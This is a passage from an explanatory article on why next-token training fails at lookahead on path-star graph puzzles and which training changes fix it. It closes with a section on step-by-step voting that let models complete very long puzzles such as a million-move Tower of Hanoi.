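| 2 paths of length 20 | 50% | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
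| 5 paths of length 5 | 20% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 paths of length 5 | 10% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| 20 paths of length 5 | 5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

With *d* paths, accuracy was about 1/*d*, which is what choosing a path at random would give. The last row is a separate case because the models struggled to fit even the training graphs with 20 paths.

To test for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first node. In the example, where the goal is 64, a model might receive 12 and then 3, which leads to 90. A model using the cheat would continue with 58 and 90. Except on the graphs with 20 paths, the models followed the supplied branch to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

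Error compounding can't explain the failure. When GPT-Mini received the correct first node, it completed even paths of length 40 with high accuracy. The chance of an error accumulated exponentially, as in LeCun's formula, but the error rate was so low that this made little difference.

In another test, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node of the path. Its accuracy stayed at chance: 50.2% with two paths of length 5, 18.9% with five and 10.4% with ten. The first node is therefore hard to learn even without the cheat, and the cheat removes the help that the rest of the path could have given.

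The failure doesn't contradict the theorem by Foster and colleagues that training on enough complete sequences produces a good model, however long the sequences are. GPT-Mini has about 21 million parameters, judging by its dimensions. With 16 bits per parameter and 200,000 training graphs, the theorem's upper bound on the squared distance is over 2,000, but that distance can never exceed 2. The bound therefore guarantees nothing here, and a model can fit every training graph without learning the task.

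Hu and colleagues got the same result with 40 times as much data. They trained a six-layer Transformer on 8 million examples of each of three shapes, and its accuracy was still no better than 1/*d*. One of these shapes, with two paths of length 5, has only eight edges, which can be listed in 40,320 different orders, so each order appeared about 200 times on average. In principle, the model could have memorised where the answer appears in the list for each order, but it didn't do even that. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports accuracy stuck at 1/*d* for an autoregressive model on graphs with five paths of length 5.

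### Reversing the path or hiding the answers

Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in two ways. In reversed training, the model learns to write the path from the goal back to the start. In teacherless training, it still learns to write the path forwards, but a meaningless symbol replaces each correct node in its input. The table shows what the model has to predict in the example, and which part of the answer it receives in addition to the edge list, start and goal:

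| Training method | First prediction | Second prediction | Third prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 85, given 12 | 21, given 12 85 | 64, given 12 85 21 |
| Reversed | 21, given 64 | 85, given 64 21 | 12, given 64 21 85 |
| Teacherless | 85, given X | 21, given X X | 64, given X X X |

Reversed training still uses teacher forcing, but each node now follows from the previous one by a single lookup, so none requires looking ahead. In teacherless training, the model can't use the cheat because its input never contains the previous node. At inference, the model again receives only the graph and the meaningless symbols, and it predicts all the nodes without reading its own output. *PaSS* (2023) had introduced this technique to speed up text generation.

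GPT-2 Large produced these results on new graphs:

| Graph | Ordinary teacher forcing | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of length 20 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of length 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of length 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of length 5 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

GPT-Mini and Mamba also scored above 96% with reversed training on every shape except the one with 20 paths, where both scored zero. The networks can evidently learn the lookups, but reversal removes the need for lookahead instead of teaching it, and it requires a developer who already knows which order makes the task easy.

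The teacherless results are better evidence that the revealed answers cause the failure. On graphs with five paths of length 5, the same network, trained on the same number of graphs, learned to choose the first node correctly, so it had enough capacity and data. To write 85 first, it had to look ahead by working out the route from 64 internally.

The order in which GPT-2 Large learned the nodes also fits this explanation. On the graphs with five paths, it became accurate on the later nodes first and on the first node last. Finding the node just before the goal takes only one lookup, so that node is the easiest to learn from the graph alone. Once the model can find it, it needs only one more lookup to find the node before it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same backward progress in teacherless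 training.

Teacherless training often fails, though. GPT-Mini learned only the easiest graphs, with two paths of length 5, and Mamba learned none. GPT-2 Large reached 98.8% accuracy on graphs with two paths of length 10 but failed at length 20. In most of these failures, the models couldn't fit even the training graphs. Without the cheat, they had no easy way to predict any part of the path, so they scored zero instead of guessing a branch and following it. GPT-2 Large was bigger than the others and already trained on text, so we can't tell which advantage mattered. Similarly, Hu and colleagues' six-layer model learned the easiest graphs with this method, but not those with five paths or with paths of length 20.

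Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried both changes on three-digit addition. GPT-Mini needed fewer examples to learn when it received no correct digits, and slightly fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse order. Some form of cheating may have slowed ordinary training, because the first digits of a sum make some later digits more likely than others. For example, if two random single digits add up to 10 or more, the last digit of the sum is most likely 0 and can't be 9. But this cheat is much less powerful than the one in the graphs, where each node completely determines the next. The addition experiment suggests that teacher forcing can make training less efficient even where it doesn't prevent learning.

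### Why checking can't supply the missing choice

Backing up after a mistake works well if the model usually picks the right step. But a model trained on path-star graphs with teacher forcing assigns about the same probability to every branch, so its probabilities don't help a checking system decide which branch to try next.

Checking each step doesn't help either. If the model in the example writes 12 3 58 90, every step follows a real edge, and the mistake only shows when the path ends at 90 instead of 64. To reject the 3 immediately, the checker would have to trace the path back from 64, which would itself solve the puzzle.

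Trying every branch still works when there are only a few, but then the checking program does a blind search and the model only fills in the easy steps.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also question whether reinforcement learning could teach the missing skill, since a model that almost never produces a good plan would almost never be rewarded. This objection is weaker for small path-star graphs, where random guesses often succeed. In a later *FAQ* about the paper, Nagarajan accepts that reinforcement learning or a chain of thought could solve the problem, but questions whether they would work equally well for creative tasks, where rewards may be rare.

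### From graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan expect similar failures wherever an early part of a text depends on a later one. Their example is a story in which two friends, Alex and Bob, try to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly attacks Alex and loses. In his final words, he reveals that he was a double agent who had orders to defeat Alex and failed on purpose. He also passes on secrets that Alex uses to defeat the king.

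An author has to think of Bob's secret before writing the attack. But in training, a model already has the attack in its input when it learns to predict the explanation. It might learn to invent explanations for earlier events without learning to plan those events. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would write stories with arbitrary twists and contrived endings, no matter how many novels it had learned from. They didn't test this conjecture, and they say that doing so would be hard. They also didn't test the largest models of the time, and they leave open whether the failure affects ordinary text generation.

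The graphs differ from stories in a way that weakens the conjecture. After the first node, each node completely determines the next, so the cheat can reduce the error on the later nodes to almost nothing. In a story, an attack by a friend can have many explanations. A model can't perfectly predict the right one from the attack alone, so the later chapters should still provide a training signal. The *FAQ* accepts that the striking failure needs paths that don't branch, and that language isn't like this.

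The fixed path length also matters. According to the *FAQ*, a model should learn the task if its training includes graphs of varying difficulty, because easy graphs can teach the steps needed for harder ones. Ordinary text varies in a similar way, from sentences that prepare for a word a moment later to plots that take a whole book to resolve. The failure also depends on giving the model a new graph in each prompt. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead had models memorise one huge graph during training, ordinary next-token training taught them to find paths they had never seen.

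The *FAQ* also warns against testing the claim by giving the puzzle to a current chatbot, which may solve it with skills it already has. The experiment concerns a model that lacks a skill and has to learn it by next-token training on examples of finished work. Even if the model eventually learns the skill, the cheat may waste data and computation.

The closest test of the story conjecture uses abstract puzzles. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed small tasks that loosely resemble creative work, such as finding new connections in a network of facts. Models trained to predict several tokens at once produced more diverse and original answers than models trained to predict only the next token. This supports the general worry, but the tasks are much simpler than stories, and the researchers designed them to require a hidden plan.

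Other researchers have looked for plans inside trained language models. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku internally activated candidate rhyme words before it began a line of verse. When the experimenters inserted a different word at that point, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. Jacopin found no such plan in four much smaller open models, although the method could have missed plans stored in another form.

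*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that planning in Qwen3 models increases with size. Some models internally represent a word such as "accountant" before writing it, and this makes them write "an" instead of "a". A model can therefore learn some lookahead from ordinary text. But when the models completed rhyming couplets, even the large ones rarely planned far ahead.

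## Why the lookahead failure happens and which training changes remove it

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the path-star failure on a copying shortcut, the Clever Hans cheat, that leaves a model to learn the first node by itself. Other researchers have since changed the task, the data and the training method to see when models succeed. They confirmed that the shortcut exists, but also found that the failure depends on several details of the experiment that have little to do with teacher forcing.

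### Whether a Transformer can represent the solution

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) showed that a Transformer can solve the puzzle with the right parameters, so the failure must have another cause. It used programs in RASP, a language whose operations can all be carried out by Transformer layers, so some Transformer can solve any task that a RASP program solves. The simplest programs trace each path one edge at a time, so longer paths need more layers. A faster program doubles the distance it covers in each round. It starts with a link from every node to the node one step away on its path, then joins pairs of links to span two steps, then four, then eight, so five rounds cover a path of 20 nodes. Frydenlund also wrote a program for the type of Transformer behind most language models, in which information flows only from earlier tokens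 to later ones. This program is more complicated because two neighbouring edges can appear in the list in either order, and each order needs its own rule.

A solution exists, so the question is why training doesn't find it. Frydenlund trained six-layer models from scratch on 2 million graphs with paths of length 5 and varied how the prompt presented the graphs. One version shuffled the order of the paths but kept the edges within each path together and in sequence. The table gives the share of 11 training runs in which the model learned the task.

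| Order of the edges | Place of the start and goal | 2 paths | 3 paths | 4 paths | 5 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shuffled | After the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully shuffled | Before the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| In sequence within each path | After the graph | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| In sequence within each path | Before the graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four versions used teacher forcing, and the copying shortcut worked in all of them, so neither is enough to cause the failure. Naming the goal first helps because the model can use it while processing the graph. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. When a path's edges stay in sequence, the first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list, so the model can find it by counting back.

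Some of the failures came from the model memorising accidental patterns in the data. Each training graph appeared with only one goal, so the model never saw that changing the goal changes the answer. When Frydenlund added a second copy of each graph with a different goal, success in the third row rose from 9% to 91% for four paths. The standard model still failed when the edges were fully shuffled. But a Transformer with a separate part that reads the whole prompt in both directions learned the shuffled task in 3 of 11 runs with three paths, still under teacher forcing.

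### Missing practice on easier steps

A year later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that standard left-to-right models can learn the fully shuffled task. Without changes, a small eight-layer model still failed on graphs of just nine nodes after 100 million fresh examples. Frydenlund argues that the revealed answers "adulterate" the training because they leave no reward for going back only one step from the goal. In the earlier example, where the path is 12 85 21 64, that step leads from 64 to 21.

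Several training changes give the model that practice. One is to hide some of the correct nodes in the model's input or replace them with random ones. With 85 hidden, the model can't look up what follows it, and the easiest way to predict 21 is to go back one step from the goal. This resembles teacherless training but hides only part of the answer. Another change is to name a random node on the path as the goal. If the prompt names 21, finding 85 takes one lookup, and a model that has learned this needs only one more lookup when the goal is 64. Mixing paths of different lengths works for the same reason.

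Frydenlund also trained models on trees and tested them on path-star graphs. The trees' side branches gave the models smaller choices to learn from, and the models learned to find the simple paths in path-star graphs, which they couldn't learn from those graphs alone.

When the goal or the path length varies, the model learns the task even though it still receives the correct previous node and can still use the shortcut. The shortcut therefore does harm mainly by removing the training signal that would have taught the intermediate steps. If that signal comes from somewhere else, a developer can leave the shortcut in place.

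Hu and colleagues had also tried varying the goal, without success. Frydenlund repeated the test under the original conditions (a fixed set of training graphs, 100 possible labels and the goal after the graph), and 3 of 20 runs succeeded. A researcher who tried only a few runs could easily have seen only failures.

One of Frydenlund's failed experiments raises doubts about whether the task tests planning. The model had to list the first node of each path together with its end node before answering. It learned to find all the first nodes and all the end nodes, and to sort one of the two sets, but it couldn't match them up. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching a given first node to its end node only requires following a chain of edges, without making any choices. The hard part seems to be learning a multi-step computation from supervision on only its result. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave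 the same explanation for why the first node is hard to learn on its own.

Frydenlund concludes that the failure should affect more complex tasks much less than Bachmann and Nagarajan feared, because such tasks usually contain easier versions of themselves. That is a reasonable expectation for ordinary text, but the experiments didn't test it. All of the training changes also became less effective as graphs grew, although Frydenlund tested no more than five paths and 15 nodes per path. Easier subproblems may make short lookahead learnable but not long lookahead.

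### Training on the question as well as the answer

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) got ordinary autoregressive models to solve fully shuffled graphs without hiding anything or changing the graphs. They trained 12-layer models on up to 50 million graphs, without repeating any, to predict the edge list as well as the path. When they scored only the path, as the earlier experiments did, learning was much slower or stalled.

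The edge list is shuffled, but it isn't entirely random. In the earlier example, the last of the nine edges is "85 21". The first eight include an edge into 85 but none out of it, and an edge out of 21 but none into it. Only "85 21" completes the three paths, so a model that keeps track of how the edges connect can predict it. Trainin and colleagues suspect that predicting the list helps because the model learns this kind of structure, but they leave the details to further work.

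The result matters for language models because pretraining teaches them to predict every token of a document, including any questions. The original path-star experiments trained models to predict only the answers, as developers often do in fine-tuning, so they may overstate how badly next-token training does on lookahead in general.

The autoregressive models still needed many training examples, and the number rose steeply with the size of the graph. Their accuracy improved in two jumps separated by a long plateau. Trainin and colleagues interpret the first jump as the point where a model masters single lookups and the second as the point where it can chain them. A researcher who stopped training on the plateau would conclude that the model couldn't learn the task.

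### Predicting tokens in any order

A developer can also train a model to fill in tokens in any order, instead of helping it look ahead from left to right. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) hid a random share of the tokens in each training example, from almost none to almost all, and trained the model to predict the hidden tokens from the rest. In one example the model might see 64 and have to predict 21, and in another it might see 21 and have to predict 85. A model trained this way solved 100% of path-star graphs with two paths, while one trained on next-token prediction solved 50%. Adding a reversed copy of each example to next-token training left accuracy at 49%.

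Their main interest was a related weakness called the reversal curse. A model that has learned "Paris is the capital of France" may be unable to name the capital of France, because it was only trained to predict the country from the city. In a test with invented pairs of items, next-token models always recalled the second item from the first but never the first from the second. The any-order model was perfect in both directions. Hiding a fixed share of the tokens during training gave only about 21% accuracy in each direction, so the variety of the training examples was essential.

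Any-order training is harder than next-token training because it includes nearly hopeless predictions, such as the last word of a novel from a few scattered pages. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the any-order model got 7.9% right in the backward direction, compared with 4.3% for a next-token model of the same size. In the forward direction, it got 11% right, compared with 14% for the next-token model. In another test, on invented biographies, the any-order model's backward recall kept improving long after its forward recall was perfect.

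### Text diffusion

Any-order training is closely related to text diffusion. Kitouni and colleagues show that their method is mathematically a diffusion model that adds noise by hiding tokens. Such a model generates text by starting with every position hidden and filling in a few at a time, in any order.

Trainin and colleagues compared diffusion with next-token prediction on the same basic network. As graphs grew, the diffusion models needed far fewer examples than the next-token models. Recordings of the order in which the diffusion models filled in the path showed that they worked from the goal back to the start. In the earlier example, they would write 64, 21 and 85 in that order, each by a single lookup.

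Trainin and colleagues tested whether this order explained the advantage by removing the difference in order between the models. Both kinds of model needed about the same number of examples when they had to write the path backwards. The same was true when they had to produce only the first node, which forced the diffusion model to look ahead too. The researchers conclude that the diffusion models had found their own shortcut and hadn't learned to look ahead. The shortcut is flexible, since on graphs with junctions at both ends the model began in the middle and worked outwards. It is unclear how much diffusion helps with problems that have no easy place to start.

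Diffusion models don't always find the backward route, either. The any-order models in Frydenlund's 2024 experiments could solve the shuffled task, but they never settled on the easy backward order, and they did as well writing the whole path in one step as in several.

Autoregressive models remain the standard, but developers have also built large diffusion language models, including one with 26 billion parameters that Google DeepMind published in 2026. Trainin and colleagues report that full-size diffusion models beat autoregressive ones on established planning tests, but they also found that the autoregressive models improved when they could write out their working first.

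### Inserting later text into the training data

A developer can also keep the training method and change the data. In *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues copied a piece of text from later in a training example and inserted it, between two special markers, before the point where the model has to make a decision. The path 12 85 21 64 becomes 12 [21] 85 21 64, where the brackets stand for the markers. This splits the difficult choice into two easy ones, because the model first predicts 21, which is one lookup back from the goal, and then 85, which is one lookup back from 21.

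Half of the training examples stayed in their original form, so the model also learned to answer directly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, on 200,000 examples and got these results when the length and position of the inserted piece varied:

| Graph | Next-token training on the original data | With inserted nodes, answering directly | With inserted nodes, writing later nodes first |
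|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of length 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 paths of length 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 paths of length 5 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 paths of length 10 | 50% | 50% | 91% |

On the shorter paths, the model chose the right branch even when it wrote no later nodes first, so practice in predicting those nodes must have changed what it computed internally before writing the first node. On paths of length 10, it had to write later nodes first to choose correctly.

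Choosing what to insert is easy in path-star graphs because the location of the difficult decision is known. Thankaraj and colleagues also tried tasks where it is less clear, such as tracing an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes in a graph. On graphs with 15 nodes, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% when the model answered directly and to 51% when it wrote a later step first.

In a test with children's stories, the researchers inserted a sentence from later in the story, with a note on how far ahead it came. A user could then specify a sentence for the story to reach. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting stories to an ordinary model's 77% of the time. When neither model had a target sentence, it preferred the new model's stories only 40% of the time, which suggests that the training may have made unguided storytelling slightly worse. They used the method only for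 fine-tuning on narrow datasets and left its use in pretraining to future work.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Of the remedies, multi-token prediction has the clearest record of use in large models. The model learns to predict the next several tokens at each position during training, but still generates one at a time when used (*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, 2026). In the path-star example, a model that has reached 12 must predict 85, 21 and 64 together. It can't find 21 by looking up what follows 85, because 85 isn't in its input yet. Thankaraj and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, as an example of the method working at scale.

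Multi-token prediction doesn't always fix the lookahead failure. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested the standard version and DeepSeek's version on graphs with five paths of length 5, and both failed even though the models predicted four tokens ahead. The paper also proposes a less demanding alternative called token-order prediction, in which the model ranks tokens by how soon they will appear. It was the only method that reached perfect accuracy on those graphs.

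Frydenlund independently tried a similar ranking, in which 85 should score above 21, 21 above 64, and all three above every node on the wrong paths. It worked better than the other ways of predicting future tokens in that study, possibly because a ranking gives partial credit. A model that scores 21 above the wrong-path nodes but misorders it relative to 85 and 64 is penalized less than one that doesn't separate 21 from the wrong-path nodes at all.

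The paper by Hu and colleagues that links path-star graphs to the parity problem also introduces the Belief State Transformer, which uses two networks. One reads the beginning of a text, the other reads the end, and together they predict the first and last tokens of the missing middle. If the beginning is the graph followed by 12, and the end is 64, the model has to predict 85, which comes after 12, and 21, which comes before 64. Predicting 21 takes a single backward lookup and provides the practice that ordinary training lacks. The Belief State Transformer solved the path-star graphs on which the paper's ordinary Transformer did no better than guessing.

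Methods that predict more of the future can make a model worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that both the Belief State Transformer and multi-token prediction had this effect to a significant degree. The paper instead trains a model to predict its own next internal state, which solved close to 100% of path-star graphs of every shape tested. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) combines the two ideas by having the model make several internal predictions before it outputs a token, and training them to match the tokens that follow. No leading language model appears to use either of these newer methods.

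Small models also gain less from multi-token prediction, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that it can harm models with around 300 million parameters. This may be why its benefits have been easier to show in large models than to study in small ones.

### Graphs that a model has memorised

Noroozizadeh and colleagues had a model memorise a graph of 10,000 paths and about 50,000 nodes. They trained it on all the edges and on the full paths to three quarters of the end points. Given one of the other end points and no edge list, the model wrote the correct path with up to 100% accuracy, whereas a random guess at the first node would be right once in 10,000 attempts.

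The model could learn the first node even when the researchers removed all the later nodes from its path training. By Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, this should have failed, because the model gets no feedback on the intermediate steps. It worked because of how the model stored the graph. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, in effect a position in space. During training, nodes on the same path moved close together, so the model could pick whichever possible first node was nearest to the goal, with one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. When the researchers froze the positions, the model failed.

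For the large graph, the set-up helped the model by making it memorise each edge in both directions and giving it a few blank tokens, which allowed it time to compute before answering. The result still suggests that a model may plan much better with knowledge it absorbed in training than with facts it first meets in a prompt. An agent working on an unfamiliar program is in the second situation.

### Tasks with many good answers

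Most writing has more than one acceptable continuation, so a single correct path is a poor model for it. Nagarajan and colleagues compare one of their creative tasks to inventing a joke like "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first because it connects the shoes with the spies.

In the task, the model learns triples of two "children" followed by the "parent" they share. The natural method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. With next-token training, the model already has both children in its input when it predicts the parent, so it never needs to pick the parent in advance. Instead, it has to learn each pair of siblings separately. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings. The model can still learn the task, but it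 needs many more examples than it would with the natural method.

The researchers scored models on the share of their outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. On this task and a similar one, adding teacherless training raised the score of Gemma 2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters, almost fivefold. Diffusion also helped smaller models. Next-token models tended to lose points by repeating training examples.

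In some of the other tasks, such as naming three nodes that form a triangle, every order of writing is equally hard, so reversing the text or rearranging it in any other fixed way can't help. However, the advantage of multi-token training should shrink as the training set grows. Nagarajan and colleagues say that next-token training wastes data, not that it makes the tasks impossible to learn.

Their only test on natural text showed a much smaller effect. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied at a given level of quality. Smaller models showed no gain, and the gain did not always appear on a second set of articles.

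### Whether the failure affects large language models

Pretraining on text seems to make the path-star task easier. Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the original path-star data with ordinary next-token training. It solved every graph with two or five paths of length 5, where the 1-billion-parameter version had done no better than chance. It still scored only 5% with 20 paths and 50% with paths of length 10. These results cover one model on four graph shapes, but they suggest that scale lets a model solve larger graphs without removing the failure. Inserting later nodes into the training data brought the same model to 100% on all four shapes.

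There is also direct evidence that large models look ahead when they write. In Anthropic's 2025 rhyme experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This shows that the model used the planned word to construct the line, since suppressing a representation it wasn't using wouldn't have changed the line.

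One such case is enough to refute the claim that a model which writes one token at a time can't choose a later word in advance. It is much weaker evidence about how common this is or how far ahead it reaches. Rhyme is a favourable case because poems and songs supply many examples, the target is only a line away, and several words will usually work, whereas only one branch of a path-star graph is correct. Anthropic also trained the model further after its initial next-token training, so the example doesn't show which stage produced the planning.

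Other findings about the inside of language models are weaker evidence of planning. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) cites research that found internal representations of people and places whose names span several tokens, but a model can have a single representation for "New York" without having planned the sentence it appears in. Hanna and Ameisen's work on Qwen3 is more informative because the planned noun changed the article before it, though that plan covered only a word or two.

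Nobody has shown that a large model trained on varied text fails at long-range planning because of teacher forcing. Testing this would require training two such models on the same text, one with next-token prediction and one with a method that rewards lookahead, and comparing them on tasks where an early decision depends on a much later one. The experiments so far make a total failure like the one on path-star graphs unlikely, because ordinary text contains many easier cases to learn from. They don't show how much data and computing power next-token training wastes, or whether the easier cases are enough to teach a model to plan a whole program or book.

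## Checking, voting and resampling

Developers can reduce errors in a model's output without training it further. They can have the model attempt each step several times and take a vote, or they can check each attempt and try again whenever one fails.

### Voting at every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, calculated how much a simple voting rule helps, in which the system repeatedly samples the model for the next step until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.

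Assume that the attempts are independent, that each is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong attempts agree with each other. The last assumption is the worst case, since wrong votes usually split. Now take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. It contains some number *w* of wrong votes and *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*ʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʷ. Reversing every vote gives a series of the same length that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is *p*ʷ(1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first series is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever *w* is. The odds that the vote picks the right answer are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ to 1, which makes its probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). A task with *s* steps succeeds if every vote does:

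P(all *s* steps right) = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If *k* is 1, the first vote decides and the expression reduces to *p*ˢ, which is LeCun's formula. Here are the results for a million steps when a single attempt is right 99% of the time:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
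| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

So with about four times the computation, a task that would almost certainly fail is nearly certain to succeed. Each vote added to the required lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. For a 90% chance, a lead of one vote is enough for about 10 steps, two votes for about 1,000, three for about 100,000 and four for about 10 million. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The votes on each step can run in parallel, so extra votes needn't make the task take longer.

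The amount of sampling needed depends heavily on how far *p* is above one half. The next table shows how much is needed for a 90% chance of getting a million steps all correct.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Lead required | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 402 | 20,100 |

If each attempt has exactly a one-half chance of being right, the right and wrong answers are equally likely to win the vote, however large a lead is required. Below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. This threshold applies when all the wrong attempts agree. If they differ, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

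Voting can't repair the lookahead failure on path-star graphs, though, because the right branch has no advantage for the votes to reveal.

### Why the steps have to be small

A developer might prefer to let the model write a long stretch of work and then vote on the whole stretch. For short stretches this works well enough. But if *m* is the number of steps in a stretch, the total cost is roughly proportional to

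*s* · *k* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹(2*p* − 1))

and *p*ᵐ⁻¹ shrinks exponentially as *m* grows. With *p* at 0.99, stretches of 10 steps cost about 1.1 times as much as single steps for the same lead, stretches of 100 cost 2.7 times as much, and stretches of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much. (Longer stretches mean fewer votes to win, so the required lead is slightly smaller, but this hardly offsets the increase.) The cost rises because two long answers rarely match. An attempt at 1,000 steps is entirely right about once in 23,000 tries, and nearly all the others contain different combinations of mistakes.

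Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting over whole answers, probably because errors at individual steps made a correct whole answer rare. Suppose a model adds up a list of numbers with 90% accuracy at each of 30 additions. It gets the final total right about 4% of the time. If it makes ten attempts, the chance that at least two of them give the right total is about 6%, so voting would usually select a wrong total. Voting also doesn't help if the model needs to write out its working to do the calculation but answers without it, because more attempts don't give it a better method.

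### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested step-by-step voting on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which reasoning-trained models' accuracy had collapsed at about eight disks. They used 20 disks, which take 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves.

The MAKER system used a separate model call for every attempt at a move. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model replied with its move and the resulting position. Once a reply had a lead of three votes, an ordinary program passed the new position to the next call. No call received the history of the game, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate in the input and cause self-conditioning.

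The researchers first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves. The rate stayed about the same as they added disks. In the earlier experiments, where a model had to write the entire solution, it made more errors per move on larger puzzles. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes, but using it for the full run would have cost much more.

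The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only the first three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially over further rounds.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a model with a persistent error rate can't complete a very long task. But the result is narrower than a million steps of independent work, because the researchers supplied the strategy, divided the task into steps and decided what information each step needed. They acknowledge that a short program could also have solved the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can execute a plan, and they leave finding the plan to later work.

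In a preliminary experiment, the model divided up a task by itself. Some calls to the model split a multiplication problem into simpler ones, others solved the parts, and others voted on the proposed divisions and solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. These tasks are much shorter than the puzzle, and there is a familiar way to divide them.

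### Errors that many attempts share

The voting formula assumes that attempts fail independently. If GPT-4.1 mini makes one error in a thousand attempts, two independent votes should both be wrong on about one of the million steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more steps with two wrong votes when their software accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

They therefore discarded any reply that exceeded 750 tokens, broke the required format, or listed a position in which one of the 20 disks was missing or appeared twice, and asked again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misread which disk was on top, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. The discarded replies were too rare to affect the average error rate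 much, but they tended to occur on the same steps, so removing them noticeably reduced the number of collisions.

Step 10,241 still took 18 rounds of voting. One peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. In some replies, the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top one, and placed disk 13 on it. Luckily, some of these replies put disk 13 at the beginning of the resulting list and others put it at the end. The system counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes, and the right move eventually won.

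A single step of this kind can ruin a whole run, yet it would barely change the average error rate over a million steps. If the right answer has only a 40% chance and the wrong votes all agree, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. It starts with *n* red checkers on the left of a row, *n* blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The two colours must swap places, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 checkers of each colour. As in the Tower of Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each move.

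The models made almost no errors on most moves, but from *n* = 12 upwards o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, as was GPT-5.2 at *n* = 15. When they failed, the models usually chose the right move but copied the new board incorrectly. For example, o4-mini tended to drop a checker from a long row of red ones. Adding votes didn't help, because the wrong answer kept winning. Each call received only the current board, so a later call couldn't correct the mistake. Pushkin and Abbé call this a no-recovery bottleneck.

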